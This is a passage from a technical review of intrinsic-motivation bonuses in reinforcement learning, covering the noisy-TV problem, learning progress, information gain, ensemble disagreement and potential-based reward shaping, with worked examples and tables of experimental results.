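With the exact formula, the ordinary TV's bonus falls quickly. For a predictor that averages the n pictures it has seen, the average bonus is 0.9/n, the part of the error that more data can remove. After five viewings the bonus is 0.18, below the Desk's task reward of 0.2, and the agent has given up only 1 unit of task reward. With k equally likely pictures the bonus is (1 − 1/k)/n, so five viewings are enough for any k, whereas an agent that counts pictures needs more viewings as k grows.

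The bonus still takes longer to fade when the error is larger. For 84-by-84-pixel static, which has an unavoidable error of 588, the bonus is 588/n and takes about 2,940 viewings to fall to 0.2. Kolter and Ng's negative result also applies to a bonus that shrinks as 1/n, so an unlucky run of task rewards can still leave the agent permanently choosing the wrong action.

### Improvement after one update

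In 1991, Schmidhuber built a system of four networks to reward improvement instead of error. It used Q-learning, a standard method for learning the values of actions, to maximize how quickly its predictions became more reliable. In a partly random environment, it could do better than earlier systems that explored by methods such as random search.

Bhaskara and Wang study a simpler version. The program measures the model's error on an observation, trains the model on that observation, measures the error again, and rewards the agent with the difference.

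This overstates progress on noise, because the program tests the model on a picture the model has just trained on. Suppose the TV predictor has averaged five pictures. Training on a sixth reduces its expected error on the next picture by only 0.03, but reduces its error on the sixth by 0.33 on average. The bonus takes nine viewings, instead of five, to fall below 0.2.

With a constant learning rate, it may never fall that far. If the predictor moves a fraction α of the way toward each new picture, the average one-step improvement settles at 1.8α. With α = 0.2, that is 0.36 per viewing, and the agent stays at the TV forever. The predictor keeps adjusting to the latest picture and forgetting earlier ones, so the program keeps recording improvements although the predictions get no better overall.

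The one-step bonus can also be too small. If the model's error on a difficult skill is 5, all of it learnable, and each visit removes 1% of the error, the exact formula gives a bonus of 5. The one-step improvement is only 0.05, which is less than the Desk's reward. The one-step bonus measures how fast the model is learning, not how much it has left to learn, so slow learning is hard to distinguish from noise.

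### Predicting the variance

An aleatoric mapping agent estimates the unavoidable error directly. Mavor-Parker and colleagues give its network two outputs for each pixel, a predicted value and a predicted variance. Apart from scaling,

bonus = squared prediction error − η × predicted variance

with both quantities summed over pixels. The weight η sets how much of the variance to subtract.

For a pixel with squared error e and predicted variance v, the network's training loss is

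e/v + λ ln v

The first term raises the loss when the predicted variance is small but errors are large, and the logarithm keeps the variance from growing without limit. If the squared error averages E, the loss is lowest at v = E/λ. With λ = 1, the total predicted variance for the ordinary TV therefore approaches 0.9. With η = 1, subtracting this variance cancels the TV's unavoidable error.

However, the loss does not separate noise from error that more training would remove, because the predicted variance moves toward the model's average error, which includes both. If the variance output learns faster than the prediction, the bonus disappears while the model still has something to learn. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* does not guarantee that the subtraction isolates the noise. An exploring agent most needs reliable variance estimates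 in new territory, but the paper notes that they may become less reliable there.

The method nevertheless avoided several noisy TVs that trapped other agents. In a grid world, a special action filled about half of the next observation with random values, and aleatoric mapping agents explored almost as well as they did without it. In Mario and Space Invaders, an added action replaced the next frame with a random photograph. Trained without task reward in these two games, aleatoric mapping agents beat those using ICM, RND or a bonus based on disagreement within an ensemble of models.

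The unmodified Atari game Bank Heist contains a similar trap. Banks reappear in random places whenever the player's car enters or leaves a maze, and the model cannot predict when dynamite will explode. An ICM agent kept driving in and out of mazes while dropping dynamite. Four of five aleatoric mapping agents explored the maze well, and the fifth stopped exploring.

These results depend on λ. In Mario, with η = 2, an agent with λ = 1 covered a distance of 715 with the television present. Raising λ to 10 reduced the predicted variance, and the distance fell to 451. In the grid world, λ = 1 was already too high. In tests with an early version of the code, an agent with λ = 1 found 85 new states without the television and 5 with it, while an agent with λ = 0.1 found 100 and 92.

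Subtracting too much turns the permanent bonus for noise into a permanent penalty, and the final policy can still be wrong. With an accurate variance estimate and η = 2, the ordinary TV gives a bonus of 0.9 − 1.8 = −0.9 at every step. If watching the TV were the task and gave a reward of 1 per step, the agent would receive a total of only 0.1 there and would choose the Desk's 0.2 instead.

In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) deliberately include such a penalty for agents that have no task reward. Their agent explores while it can still learn and afterward prefers predictable places.

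### Explaining the randomness afterward

Curiosity in Hindsight gives the model extra information that should reduce the remaining error to zero. Jarrett and colleagues illustrate the idea with a bet on a die. A player who bets on six and loses could not have predicted the loss. Afterward, a player who knows the rules can infer that the die showed a number from one to five, which makes the loss certain. A player who cannot explain the result even afterward still has something to learn about the game.

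The program uses two networks. A generator receives the state, the action and the outcome, and produces a summary z of whatever was random. A reconstructor then reconstructs the outcome from the state, the action and z, and its error forms part of the bonus. If z simply copied the outcome, this error would be zero everywhere and the agent would have no reason to explore. The training loss therefore also penalizes statistical dependence between z and the state and action, and the same penalty is part of the bonus.

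For the ordinary TV, z could be a number from 1 to 10 that identifies the picture. At the Desk, the number has no effect on what the agent sees, but the generator must still draw it at random from 1 to 10, because otherwise z would reveal whether the agent had chosen Desk or TV. Once the reconstructor has learned which picture belongs to each number, the bonus is zero for both actions.

Jarrett and colleagues prove that the bonus vanishes on every transition the agent visits if the networks can represent the environment exactly and training finds their best settings. With enough weight on the reconstruction error, the bonus also never falls below a standard measure of the distance between the true probabilities and the model's, so it cannot vanish while the model is still wrong.

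The implementation has to estimate how much z depends on the state and action, so it trains another network to pick out the correct z from alternatives taken from other transitions. This estimate tends to be too low unless that network is optimal and the number of alternatives is very large. When it is too low, predictable information can leak into z, and the bonus may fade before the agent has learned that information.

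The team added the method to BYOL-Explore, a curiosity method that predicts learned features of future observations. In one small maze, standing still covered the view with random pixels, and the original agent stood still endlessly. The hindsight agent explored as well as it did in a maze without noise. In Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions and no task reward, the original agent made almost no progress, while the hindsight agent discovered most of the rooms. Without sticky actions, the two performed equally well. These comparisons rest on three runs each.

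### Comparing the model with its previous version

Hou and colleagues designed Learning Progress Monitoring, or LPM, to measure improvement without relying on a single before-and-after comparison. The program updates its prediction model at intervals. A second network, the error model, learns how large the previous version's error typically was for each observation and action. The bonus is

bonus = predicted log error of the previous version − log error of the current version

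LPM tests the current version of the model on an observation before training it on that observation, so it avoids the false improvement that affects the one-step bonus. When the agent watches the TV, successive versions soon have about the same error, so the average bonus approaches zero.

The logarithm makes the bonus depend on the proportion by which the error falls. Halving the error gives a bonus of about 0.69, whether the error drops from 100 to 50 or from 0.002 to 0.001. An agent could therefore keep earning a bonus for refining predictions that are already nearly perfect.

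Assuming independent, normally distributed noise, Hou and colleagues prove that the bonus is at least a fixed multiple of information gain (here, the reduction in uncertainty about the model's parameters). They call the bonus a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the inequality is weaker than that because it allows a large bonus when the gain is small. The theorem also averages over possible settings of the model's parameters, whereas the program uses a single earlier model and averages its errors over stored observations.

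The bonus turns negative where the current version of the model does worse than the previous one. If it does worse because the environment changed, the penalty drives the agent away from a place with something new to learn. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue in *Why learning progress needs absolute values* that the usual signed formula can be suboptimal, and propose rewarding the absolute size of the change. But random fluctuations in the measured error cancel only if they keep their signs, so absolute values could restore a lasting bonus for noise.

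Hou and colleagues found that LPM stopped rewarding noise sooner than aleatoric mapping did. They used Mavor-Parker and colleagues' test, in which a model is trained on both predictable and random pairs of handwritten digits. LPM's bonus reached zero for both kinds after about 150 training steps. The aleatoric mapping bonus took about 400, and until then random pairs earned more than predictable ones, so an agent would have temporarily favored them.

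The table shows results from a driving task. In the noisy version, the agent could choose an action that froze the car and produced a random observation. Hou and colleagues divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and measured the share of regions each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
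| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Aleatoric mapping | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| ICM | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise reduced LPM's coverage the least, but without noise LPM covered less than ICM or the ensemble. Its lead over the ensemble in the noisy version is uncertain, because LPM's result has a spread of about 15 points.

The advantage was clearer in a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 reachable states. LPM visited the most states both when one wall showed static (1,434) and when idling replaced the view with a random photograph (1,340). In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM's bonus declined as the agent exhausted the familiar area, then jumped after about 20 million steps when the agent entered a new region.

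### Learning the noise floor

Curiosity-Critic replaces the after-update error of the one-step method with a learned average. A small network, the critic, learns to predict the error that remains after each update for a given state and action. The bonus is the model's current error minus the critic's prediction. Bhaskara and Wang expect the critic to learn sooner than the model because it predicts only the size of the error, not what the agent will see. It can also apply what it learns in one place to similar places.

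Averaging makes the baseline steadier but does not remove the false improvement on noise, because the critic's training data still come from observations that the model has just trained on. For the TV predictor with α = 0.2, the average error is 1.0 before an update and 0.64 after it, so even a critic that predicted 0.64 exactly would leave a bonus of 0.36. Smaller updates shrink this bias in proportion.

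The critic's overestimates are also harder to correct than its underestimates. If its estimate for a noisy place is too low, the bonus stays high, the agent returns, and the additional visits correct the estimate. If its estimate for a learnable place is too high, the bonus vanishes and the agent has no incentive to return. Bhaskara and Wang do not prove that the critic finds the true floor.

They tested the method in a grid of 30 by 30 cells, with no task reward. Each cell in the left half always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while cells in the right half showed a new random pattern at every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured the model's average error on the learnable left half. The table gives averages over five runs.

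| Bonus | Final error | Late steps in the learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| One-step improvement | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| Visit count | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| RND, given the agent's position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| RND, given the pixels | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Same formula with the true noise floor | 1.74 | 95.3% |

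One-step improvement ended with a higher error than random exploration on average, although the individual runs overlap (2.39 to 3.42 against 2.03 to 3.08). Random exploration is a strong baseline here because the grid has no walls and the agent starts next to the learnable half. Curiosity-Critic was also faster than one-step improvement, bringing the error below 3 after 13,400 steps compared with 34,400.

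The poor result for visit counts is harder to explain. Bhaskara and Wang attribute it to time wasted on random cells, but the counting agent spent a larger share of its late steps in the learnable half than the random agent did. Something else must have contributed, perhaps which cells the counting agent visited and in what order.

The grid is also unusually easy for a critic. The best prediction for a random pixel is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 whether the pixel is black or white. Once the model has learned this, its total error is √200 × 0.5 ≈ 7.07 for every random pattern, so the critic has only one constant to learn. The critic's average estimate for the random half came within 5% of that value after 400 steps. Noise whose size varies from one visit to the next would take longer to average out, and Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested the method on video games or robots.

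### Learning progress and noise in people

People seem to follow learning progress, but random things attract them too. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, let 382 people choose among four guessing games, one of which was random and therefore unlearnable. A model that combined recent progress with the rate of correct answers predicted their choices better than either factor alone. Yet participants told to learn as much as possible spent 36.9% of their turns on the random game, more than the 25% expected by chance. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, found that learning progress and novelty both influenced the choices of 102 children. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic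 environments*, tested something closer to a noisy TV. Their 57 participants searched for cash prizes in a network of 61 images, 50 of which formed a region where most clicks led to another image at random. Participants who had found only the smallest prize kept exploring this region and showed no sign of losing interest over the four later rounds. They had some reason to keep searching, but a few participants who already knew the way to the largest prize also kept going back. An algorithm that sought rarely seen images predicted people's choices better than algorithms that sought surprise or information gain.

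## Rewarding information gain

Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the environment works, whereas learning progress measures how much a model's errors shrink. To calculate information gain, the agent needs a set of hypotheses about the environment, a probability for each, and Bayes' rule to update those probabilities. If every hypothesis makes the same prediction about a noisy event, seeing the outcome doesn't change their probabilities, so the agent gets no bonus.

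### From changed beliefs to a usable formula

Let p(θ) be the probability of hypothesis θ before the agent makes an observation o, and p(θ|o) its probability afterward. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, define information gain as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

gain = Σ p(θ|o) ln [p(θ|o)/p(θ)]

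where the sum runs over hypotheses. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) instead defines it as the fall in entropy from the old beliefs to the new ones. The two definitions agree on average but can differ for a single observation. If an agent was 99% sure of one of two hypotheses and drops to 50%, its entropy has risen, so the second definition gives a negative gain. The divergence is never negative.

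Before acting, the agent does not know what it will observe, so it averages the gain over the possible observations. By Bayes' rule,

p(θ|o)/p(θ) = p(o|θ)/p(o)

where p(o|θ) is the prediction of one hypothesis and p(o) is the average prediction, weighted by the hypotheses' probabilities. Putting this into the first formula and averaging gives

expected gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of each hypothesis's prediction

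The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about the next observation. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew which hypothesis was true, so it measures the noise. Caron and colleagues point out that this form has the practical advantage of letting the agent evaluate an action before taking it, without first updating its beliefs.

The table shows three agents about to flip a coin. Each has two equally likely hypotheses. Entropies are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

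| Hypotheses about the coin | Entropy of average prediction | Average entropy | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads, or always tails | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 90% heads, or 90% tails | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| Fair under both hypotheses | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

All three agents are equally unsure of the next flip, so a bonus for surprise would give them the same reward on average. A bonus for information gain would give the third agent nothing, because the flip cannot help it choose between its hypotheses.

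### Knowledge-seeking agents

Researchers first worked out the difference between surprise and information gain for idealised agents with unlimited computing power. Such an agent considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones a higher prior probability. A knowledge-seeking agent has no task reward and acts only to learn which environment it is in.

Laurent Orseau's 2011 version maximised surprise. This works in deterministic environments, where each hypothesis predicts a single outcome with certainty. The noise term is then zero, so expected surprise equals expected information gain. In a random environment the noise term is positive, so the two differ. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that his earlier agent "may stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

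In *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (2013), Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter replaced surprise with information gain as the agent's reward. They proved that the new agent, KL-KSA, does not treat noise as information. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. Viteri and colleagues later showed that, in a small environment with an alarm and a random display, an agent rewarded for surprise can prefer the display at every discount factor.

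Noise cannot sustain the new bonus, as the case of a finite set of hypotheses shows. Sun and colleagues prove that information gain is additive in expectation, meaning that the expected gain from two observations equals the expected gain from the first plus the expected further gain from the second. The expected total cannot exceed the entropy of the agent's initial beliefs. With 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, the agent can expect at most ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats over its lifetime, whatever it does. A surprise bonus has no such limit, because the agent receives ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats every time it watches the ten-picture TV.

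The idealised agents cannot run on any computer. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, show that for a finite lifetime, a program can approach a nearly optimal knowledge-seeking policy by repeatedly revising its answer, but there may be no way to tell when the answer has become final.

An agent can also seek knowledge to help it perform a task. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) describes an agent called BayesExp, which normally maximises task reward. When the information it could expect to gain exceeds a threshold, it switches to seeking only information for a limited period. The threshold shrinks toward zero over time. According to Leike and Hutter, Lattimore proved that the agent's performance, averaged over time, converges to the optimum in every environment of a very broad computable class.

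### Eleven viewings of the television

In the Desk and TV example, suppose the agent knows the Desk but does not know how often the TV shows each of its ten pictures. It starts with a uniform Dirichlet prior, which treats every possible set of ten probabilities as equally likely. This prior is equivalent to one imaginary viewing of each picture, so after n real viewings the counts add up to A = n + 10.

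Sun and colleagues give a formula for the expected gain from one more observation. If each picture has appeared equally often, it simplifies to

expected gain = ln 10 − ψ(A + 1) + ψ(A/10 + 1)

where ψ is the digamma function, a smooth function close to the natural logarithm for large arguments. The expected gain is 0.374 nats for the first viewing. It falls to about 0.205 after ten viewings and 0.196 after eleven. With β = 1, the Desk's task reward of 0.2 then outweighs it, and the agent leaves for good, having given up 2.2 units of task reward.

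As A grows, the bonus approaches 4.5/A. An agent that watched for a million steps would collect only about 51 nats while giving up 200,000 units of task reward. The unit of the bonus matters as much as β. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so an agent with the same β and a bonus measured in bits would watch 21 times before leaving.

The bonus fades more slowly when there are more possible pictures. With a million pictures and the same kind of prior, the agent needs about 1.3 million viewings before the bonus falls below 0.2. On a screen of static with 2^235,200 possible pictures, the bonus stays near 0.42 nats for any practical length of time. Each viewing still changes the agent's beliefs about which pictures are common, but the agent will never see enough pictures for these changes to be useful.

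A different set of hypotheses removes this trap. Suppose the agent assumes that each pixel is independently black or white, with one unknown probability of black for the whole screen. A single screen provides thousands of samples for estimating that probability. On an 84-by-84 screen, the bonus falls below 0.2 after three viewings, even though no picture repeats. Information gain therefore stops rewarding noise only if the agent's hypotheses can represent it as noise.

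Sun and colleagues describe a more extreme case with an endless supply of slot machines that have more and more possible outcomes. If new machines become available fast enough, the agent's expected total information gain is infinite even with discounting. They conclude that an environment must limit either its total information or how quickly that information grows.

### When the bonus provably fades

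The TV example has a convenient formula, but most environments do not. Caron and colleagues prove a more general result for environments of the form

next state = f(state, action) + noise

where the function f is unknown and the noise follows a normal distribution with constant variance. They make two main assumptions about the agent's beliefs:

- The truth lies within the prior's reach. The prior gives positive probability to models as close to the true one as anyone might ask.
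- Data can distinguish the truth from models that are far from it. Some statistical test must do this with an error probability that shrinks exponentially as data accumulate.

The agent's beliefs then concentrate on the truth, by a theorem Schwartz published in 1965. Once they have, another observation barely changes them, so the bonus tends to zero. State values under the combined reward therefore converge to those under the task reward alone.

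The last step of the proof subtracts the entropies of two beliefs that are both certain of the same model. If the unknown quantity is continuous, both entropies are minus infinity, so their difference is undefined. If the function is bounded, the prediction formula gives a sounder argument. As the plausible hypotheses come to make the same predictions, the entropy of their average prediction approaches the average entropy of their individual predictions, so the difference tends to zero.

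With further assumptions about smoothness, Caron and colleagues give a rate of

n^(−1/(2 + d/α))

for n observations, where d is the number of state and action dimensions and α measures how smooth f is. For d = 2 and α = 2, this is n^(−1/3), so reducing the bound tenfold takes a thousand times as much data. With d = 10 it takes ten million times as much. The rate assumes passive or random sampling, and active exploration can sometimes improve on it.

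This is the rate at which beliefs about f converge, but the information gain itself can fall faster. When an agent estimates a single average from n noisy observations, its typical error shrinks as 1/√n, while its information gain shrinks as 1/(2n). A bonus that shrinks faster distorts the task for less time, but it also carries the risk that Kolter and Ng identified in bonuses that fade too quickly.

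If the prior excludes the truth, the bonus may keep returning. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only "90% heads" and "90% tails", starting at even odds. Its expected information gain is 0.37 nats before the first flip and 0.15 after it. Whenever the agent has seen equal numbers of heads and tails, its odds are even again and the expected gain returns to 0.37. If the agent keeps flipping, this happens infinitely often, though more and more rarely.

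Caron and colleagues also tested noise that varies from state to state, which their theorem does not cover. They used Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and added more noise at high speeds and near the valley floor. Their information-gain estimate approached zero as the model learned, while prediction error and the entropy of the average prediction levelled off at higher values.

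In a further test, the agents used their learned models to plan 100 steps ahead. With information gain as the bonus, they reached the goal within 1,000 steps in 18 of 20 runs with varying noise and 17 of 20 with constant noise. With predictive entropy as the bonus, they succeeded in 8 and 10 runs, respectively. In the constant-noise version, agents with the same information-gain bonus but no planning never reached the goal in that time.

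### Approximating beliefs with neural networks

A neural network may have millions of weights, and calculating information gain exactly would require a probability for every possible combination of weights. VIME (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) uses a simpler distribution over the weights instead. After a transition, it updates the distribution and rewards the agent according to how much the distribution changed. Caron and colleagues point out that such a bonus is available only after the agent has seen the result, which makes it awkward to use in planning.

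An ensemble can approximate information gain with less computation. The program trains several networks to predict the next observation and treats them as equally likely hypotheses. Information gain is then the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction minus the average entropy of its members' predictions. If all the members predict the same probabilities, the difference is zero, even when the outcome is random.

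*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) uses a simpler quantity, the variance of the members' predictions. Each member predicts one average outcome instead of a full set of probabilities. For the ordinary TV, every member should eventually predict 0.1 for each of the ten pictures. The variance then falls to zero, although every prediction still has an error of 0.9.

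Plan2Explore (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) uses this variance inside a learned world model. The agent imagines sequences of actions, looks for places where the ensemble's predictions would differ, and learns to go there. It can therefore seek out uncertainty it has not yet encountered. Joseph and colleagues criticize Plan2Explore for scoring each imagined step separately, which means a sequence can earn the full bonus several times for the same gap in the model.

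Their own method, Conditional Information Gain or CIG, subtracts the repetition:

bonus = ln(disagreement + noise − overlap with earlier steps)

Here "noise" is an estimate of the average prediction noise, and "overlap" is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps in the same imagined sequence already account for. Suppose the disagreement is 1 at each of two steps and the noise is 0.1. The quantity inside the logarithm is 1.1 at both steps if the ensemble members differ in unrelated ways at the two steps, but it falls to 1.1 − 1/1.1 ≈ 0.19 at the second step if they differ in exactly the same way.

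As disagreement disappears, this bonus approaches the logarithm of the noise estimate, which is constant across steps, rather than zero. Joseph and colleagues trained their agents without task reward in settings where a constant has little effect. A designer who added the bonus to a task reward would first have to subtract this constant, especially if episodes could end early. Joseph and colleagues' program also rescales the bonus by its recent spread, which can cancel part of the decay, as it can for RND.

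### Twelve tasks, with and without noise

Joseph and colleagues compared CIG with six other bonuses on seven tasks, and repeated five of them with a noisy TV. Three tasks were grid worlds with locked doors, keys and rooms that changed every episode. The others involved a four-legged robot in a maze or a robot arm that moved objects and pressed buttons. Every method used the same world model and ran five times on each task.

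The agent could trigger the noise itself. In two of the three grid worlds, a "drop" action that was useless for the task gave the floor new random colours. In the third, the same action changed the colour of an orb. The maze walls changed colour when one component of the robot's action exceeded a threshold, and the arm changed colour when it pressed the middle button of a puzzle.

The six baselines were Plan2Explore, RND, ICM, E3B, the product of the E3B and Plan2Explore bonuses, and APT, which rewards states far from their nearest neighbours. In the grid worlds, the score is how often the agent happened to solve the task while exploring. In the robot environments, it is how much of the available space or how many configurations the agent covered. Joseph and colleagues report the scores mainly as curves, so the table compares rankings.

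| Task | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom | CIG had about ten times Plan2Explore's successes; the product trailed both | CIG led Plan2Explore; the other five were near zero |
| KeyCorridor | CIG and APT were similar; Plan2Explore was behind, then the product | CIG led Plan2Explore; the other five were near zero |
| ObstructedMaze | APT had about twice CIG's successes | CIG led Plan2Explore; the other five were near zero |
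| AntMaze | CIG led, then the product; Plan2Explore and ICM trailed; APT, E3B and RND stalled | CIG kept nearly all its coverage; the product and Plan2Explore lost some; the other four stalled near the start |
| Button puzzle | CIG, APT and ICM were similar; the product was close; Plan2Explore trailed them | The product led; CIG, Plan2Explore and RND kept most of their coverage; APT and ICM lost more |
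| Three cubes | CIG led by a wide margin; Plan2Explore was next; the product was lower | Not tested |
| Tabletop scene | Plan2Explore and RND reached full coverage before CIG | Not tested |

E3B was among the weakest methods in every grid world and ranked last overall across the twelve tests. For each of the six rivals, the estimated probability that CIG would score higher on a randomly chosen task was above 0.79.

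The grid worlds give the clearest evidence about noisy TVs, because only the two methods based purely on ensemble disagreement kept solving the tasks. The product of E3B and Plan2Explore failed there, even though one of its factors was ensemble disagreement. But it did best on the noisy button puzzle, which Joseph and colleagues could not explain. They say CIG was in the top group on every task, but APT was well ahead on ObstructedMaze without noise.

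CIG and Plan2Explore use the same kind of ensemble to filter out noise, so Joseph and colleagues attribute CIG's lead to what its bonus adds to step-by-step disagreement rather than to better noise resistance. In a test on AntMaze, versions without the overlap correction learned more slowly. The correction takes more computation as imagined sequences get longer, and the experiments used sequences of only 15 steps.

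### How ensembles fail

Joseph and colleagues call ensemble methods immune to this kind of noise "by construction". That holds only once the members have converged. Suppose each member moves its prediction a fraction α of the way toward a picture drawn separately from the agent's memory. For a large ensemble watching the ten-picture TV, the variance settles at

0.9α/(2 − α)

With α = 0.2 this is 0.1, and the agent returns to the Desk. With α = 0.4 it is about 0.23, and the agent stays at the TV forever. A learning rate that shrinks over time would prevent the agent from getting stuck there.

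Disagreement may also fade at very different speeds in different places. If each member averages n independent samples with noise variance σ², their predictions differ with a variance of σ²/n. A place with a hundred times the noise variance then needs a hundred times as many visits before its bonus falls to the same level. True information gain has no such preference. For a normally distributed outcome with known noise, it is approximately

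½ ln(1 + disagreement/σ²)

which becomes ½ ln(1 + 1/n) for any amount of noise. The ensemble of Caron and colleagues can make this correction, because each member also predicts how noisy the outcome will be. CIG uses one noise estimate for the whole environment, so it cannot distinguish a noisy place from a quiet one in this way.

The opposite failure occurs when the ensemble members share an error. The five networks in the CIG experiments had the same design and training data and differed only in their starting weights. If all five make the same wrong prediction, their disagreement is zero and the agent has no incentive to investigate. Furutanpey and Dustdar found an extreme case in an ensemble that estimated future rewards instead of observations. Its members became so similar that their variance fell to about 10⁻⁷, far too low to reflect what the agent still had to learn, so their agent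 relied on a count-based bonus.

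## Potential-based bonuses that cannot move the optimum

The bonuses described so far distort the task until they fade, and some of them never do. A potential-based bonus does not need to fade. If φ(s) is the potential of state s, the bonus for one step is the discounted change in potential:

bonus = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Here s is the state before the action and s′ is the state after it.

Bahrpeyma describes the failure that led to this formula. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal and gave it a bonus for progress. The agent rode in circles, collecting the bonus each time it approached the goal, and never reached it. With a potential-based bonus, riding away from the goal would have cancelled the reward the agent had gained by riding closer.

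### Why the changes cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a bonus of this form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The proof adds up the discounted bonuses along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + …

The γφ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γφ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later step. After T steps, only γ^T φ(s_T) − φ(s₀) remains. If φ is bounded, the first term tends to zero as T grows. The bonus therefore changes every policy's return by −φ(s₀), so the policies' ranking stays the same.

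Suppose the TV has a potential of 1 and the Desk a potential of 0, with γ = 0.99. Moving from the Desk to the TV earns a bonus of 0.99, but each further step in front of the TV brings a penalty of 0.01. If the agent stays forever, the discounted penalties add up to 0.99, so it gains nothing by watching.

Ng and colleagues also proved that if a designer doesn't know how the environment behaves or what it rewards, essentially only potential-based bonuses for single transitions are guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

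Tasks that end need one more condition. If an episode stops after N steps, the term γ^N φ(s_N) remains and depends on where the agent finishes. An agent might then choose an exit with a high potential over one with a high task reward. Grześ showed in 2017 that setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode solves this.

### Why novelty bonuses fall outside the theorem

The 1999 theorem covers potentials that depend only on the state. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* that almost no exploration bonus depends only on a single transition. A count-based bonus shrinks with every visit, and RND's bonus depends on every image its predictor has trained on, so a fixed potential over states cannot reproduce either one.

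Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem in 2012 to potentials that change over time. Each bonus must subtract the potential s had when the agent left it and add the potential s′ had when the agent arrived. Bahrpeyma warns that programs that learn from stored experience can break this pairing. If a program recalculates the arrival term with a newer potential but keeps the old departure term, the terms no longer cancel in the sum.

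Forbes and colleagues go further and let the potential depend on anything, including the whole of training. For an episode of N steps, they prove that optimal policies stay the same if the expected value of

γ^(N−t) φ_N − φ_t

does not depend on the action the agent takes at step t. This expression is what the bonuses from step t onward add up to. The problem is then to find a potential that meets the condition and still rewards novelty.

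### Taking the bonus back

Their solution, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), gives the agent its ordinary bonus at every step except the last. At the last step, it subtracts all the earlier bonuses, each scaled up to offset the discounting since the agent received it. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the start of a 100-step episode leads to a deduction of about 2.7 at the end.

Over the whole episode, the discounted bonuses and the deduction add up to zero. From any later step onward, they add up to the negative of the bonuses already collected, which the agent can no longer change. The proof requires that episodes end and that each bonus be independent of later actions. Counts, ICM and RND meet the second condition, but empowerment generally does not.

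If the agent expected the deduction from the start, the deduction would cancel the bonus's encouragement to explore as well as its distortion of the optimum. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*. They place the deduction at the end because the delay makes it hard for the agent to learn that the bonus is worthless in the long run, so the agent explores in the meantime.

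Because bonuses are usually positive, the delay may cause the agent to first learn that the start of an episode is good and the end is bad, which is misleading if the goal is at the end. A normalized version of PBIM subtracts the average bonus at each step to prevent this.

The same paper introduces generalized reward matching (GRM), which lets the program take back each bonus at any later time. A matching function specifies what fraction of each bonus the program deducts at each later step, again correcting for discounting. The fractions for each bonus must add up to 1. Forbes and colleagues prove that GRM covers exactly the same bonuses as their general potential-based form.

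The tests use a fixed delay of D steps, with any remaining deductions made at the end of the episode. A delay of zero cancels every bonus immediately, and a very long delay gives PBIM.

One test used a small grid in which the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent received a bonus of α/n on its n-th visit to a cell within an episode, counted separately with and without the key. The goal's reward was 1. With α = 0.02 and γ = 0.995, delaying the goal by one step reduces its discounted reward by at most 0.005. A second visit to a cell adds 0.01 and a third adds 0.0067, so the best policy for the combined reward is to delay reaching the goal and collect more bonuses. The table shows the results over 10 million training steps.

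| Bonus | Training steps to converge | Steps per episode afterward |
|---|---|---|
| None | never | 635 |
| Plain | 2.9 million | 60.5 |
| PBIM | never | 636 |
| PBIM, normalized | 1.7 million | 51.8 |
| GRM, D = 10 | 1.2 million | 37.6 |
| GRM, D = 10, normalized | 1.5 million | 37.1 |
| GRM, D = 1 | never | 635 |
| GRM, D = 1, normalized | 2.6 million | 36.3 |

The plain bonus made the task learnable, but the agent still wasted more than 20 steps per episode. PBIM provably gives the agent no incentive to waste steps, yet with the normalized version it still wasted about 15 after 10 million steps of training, and without normalization it never learned the task. The shorter delays did better, although the figures come from parallel copies of the environment within a training run and may not reflect differences between runs.

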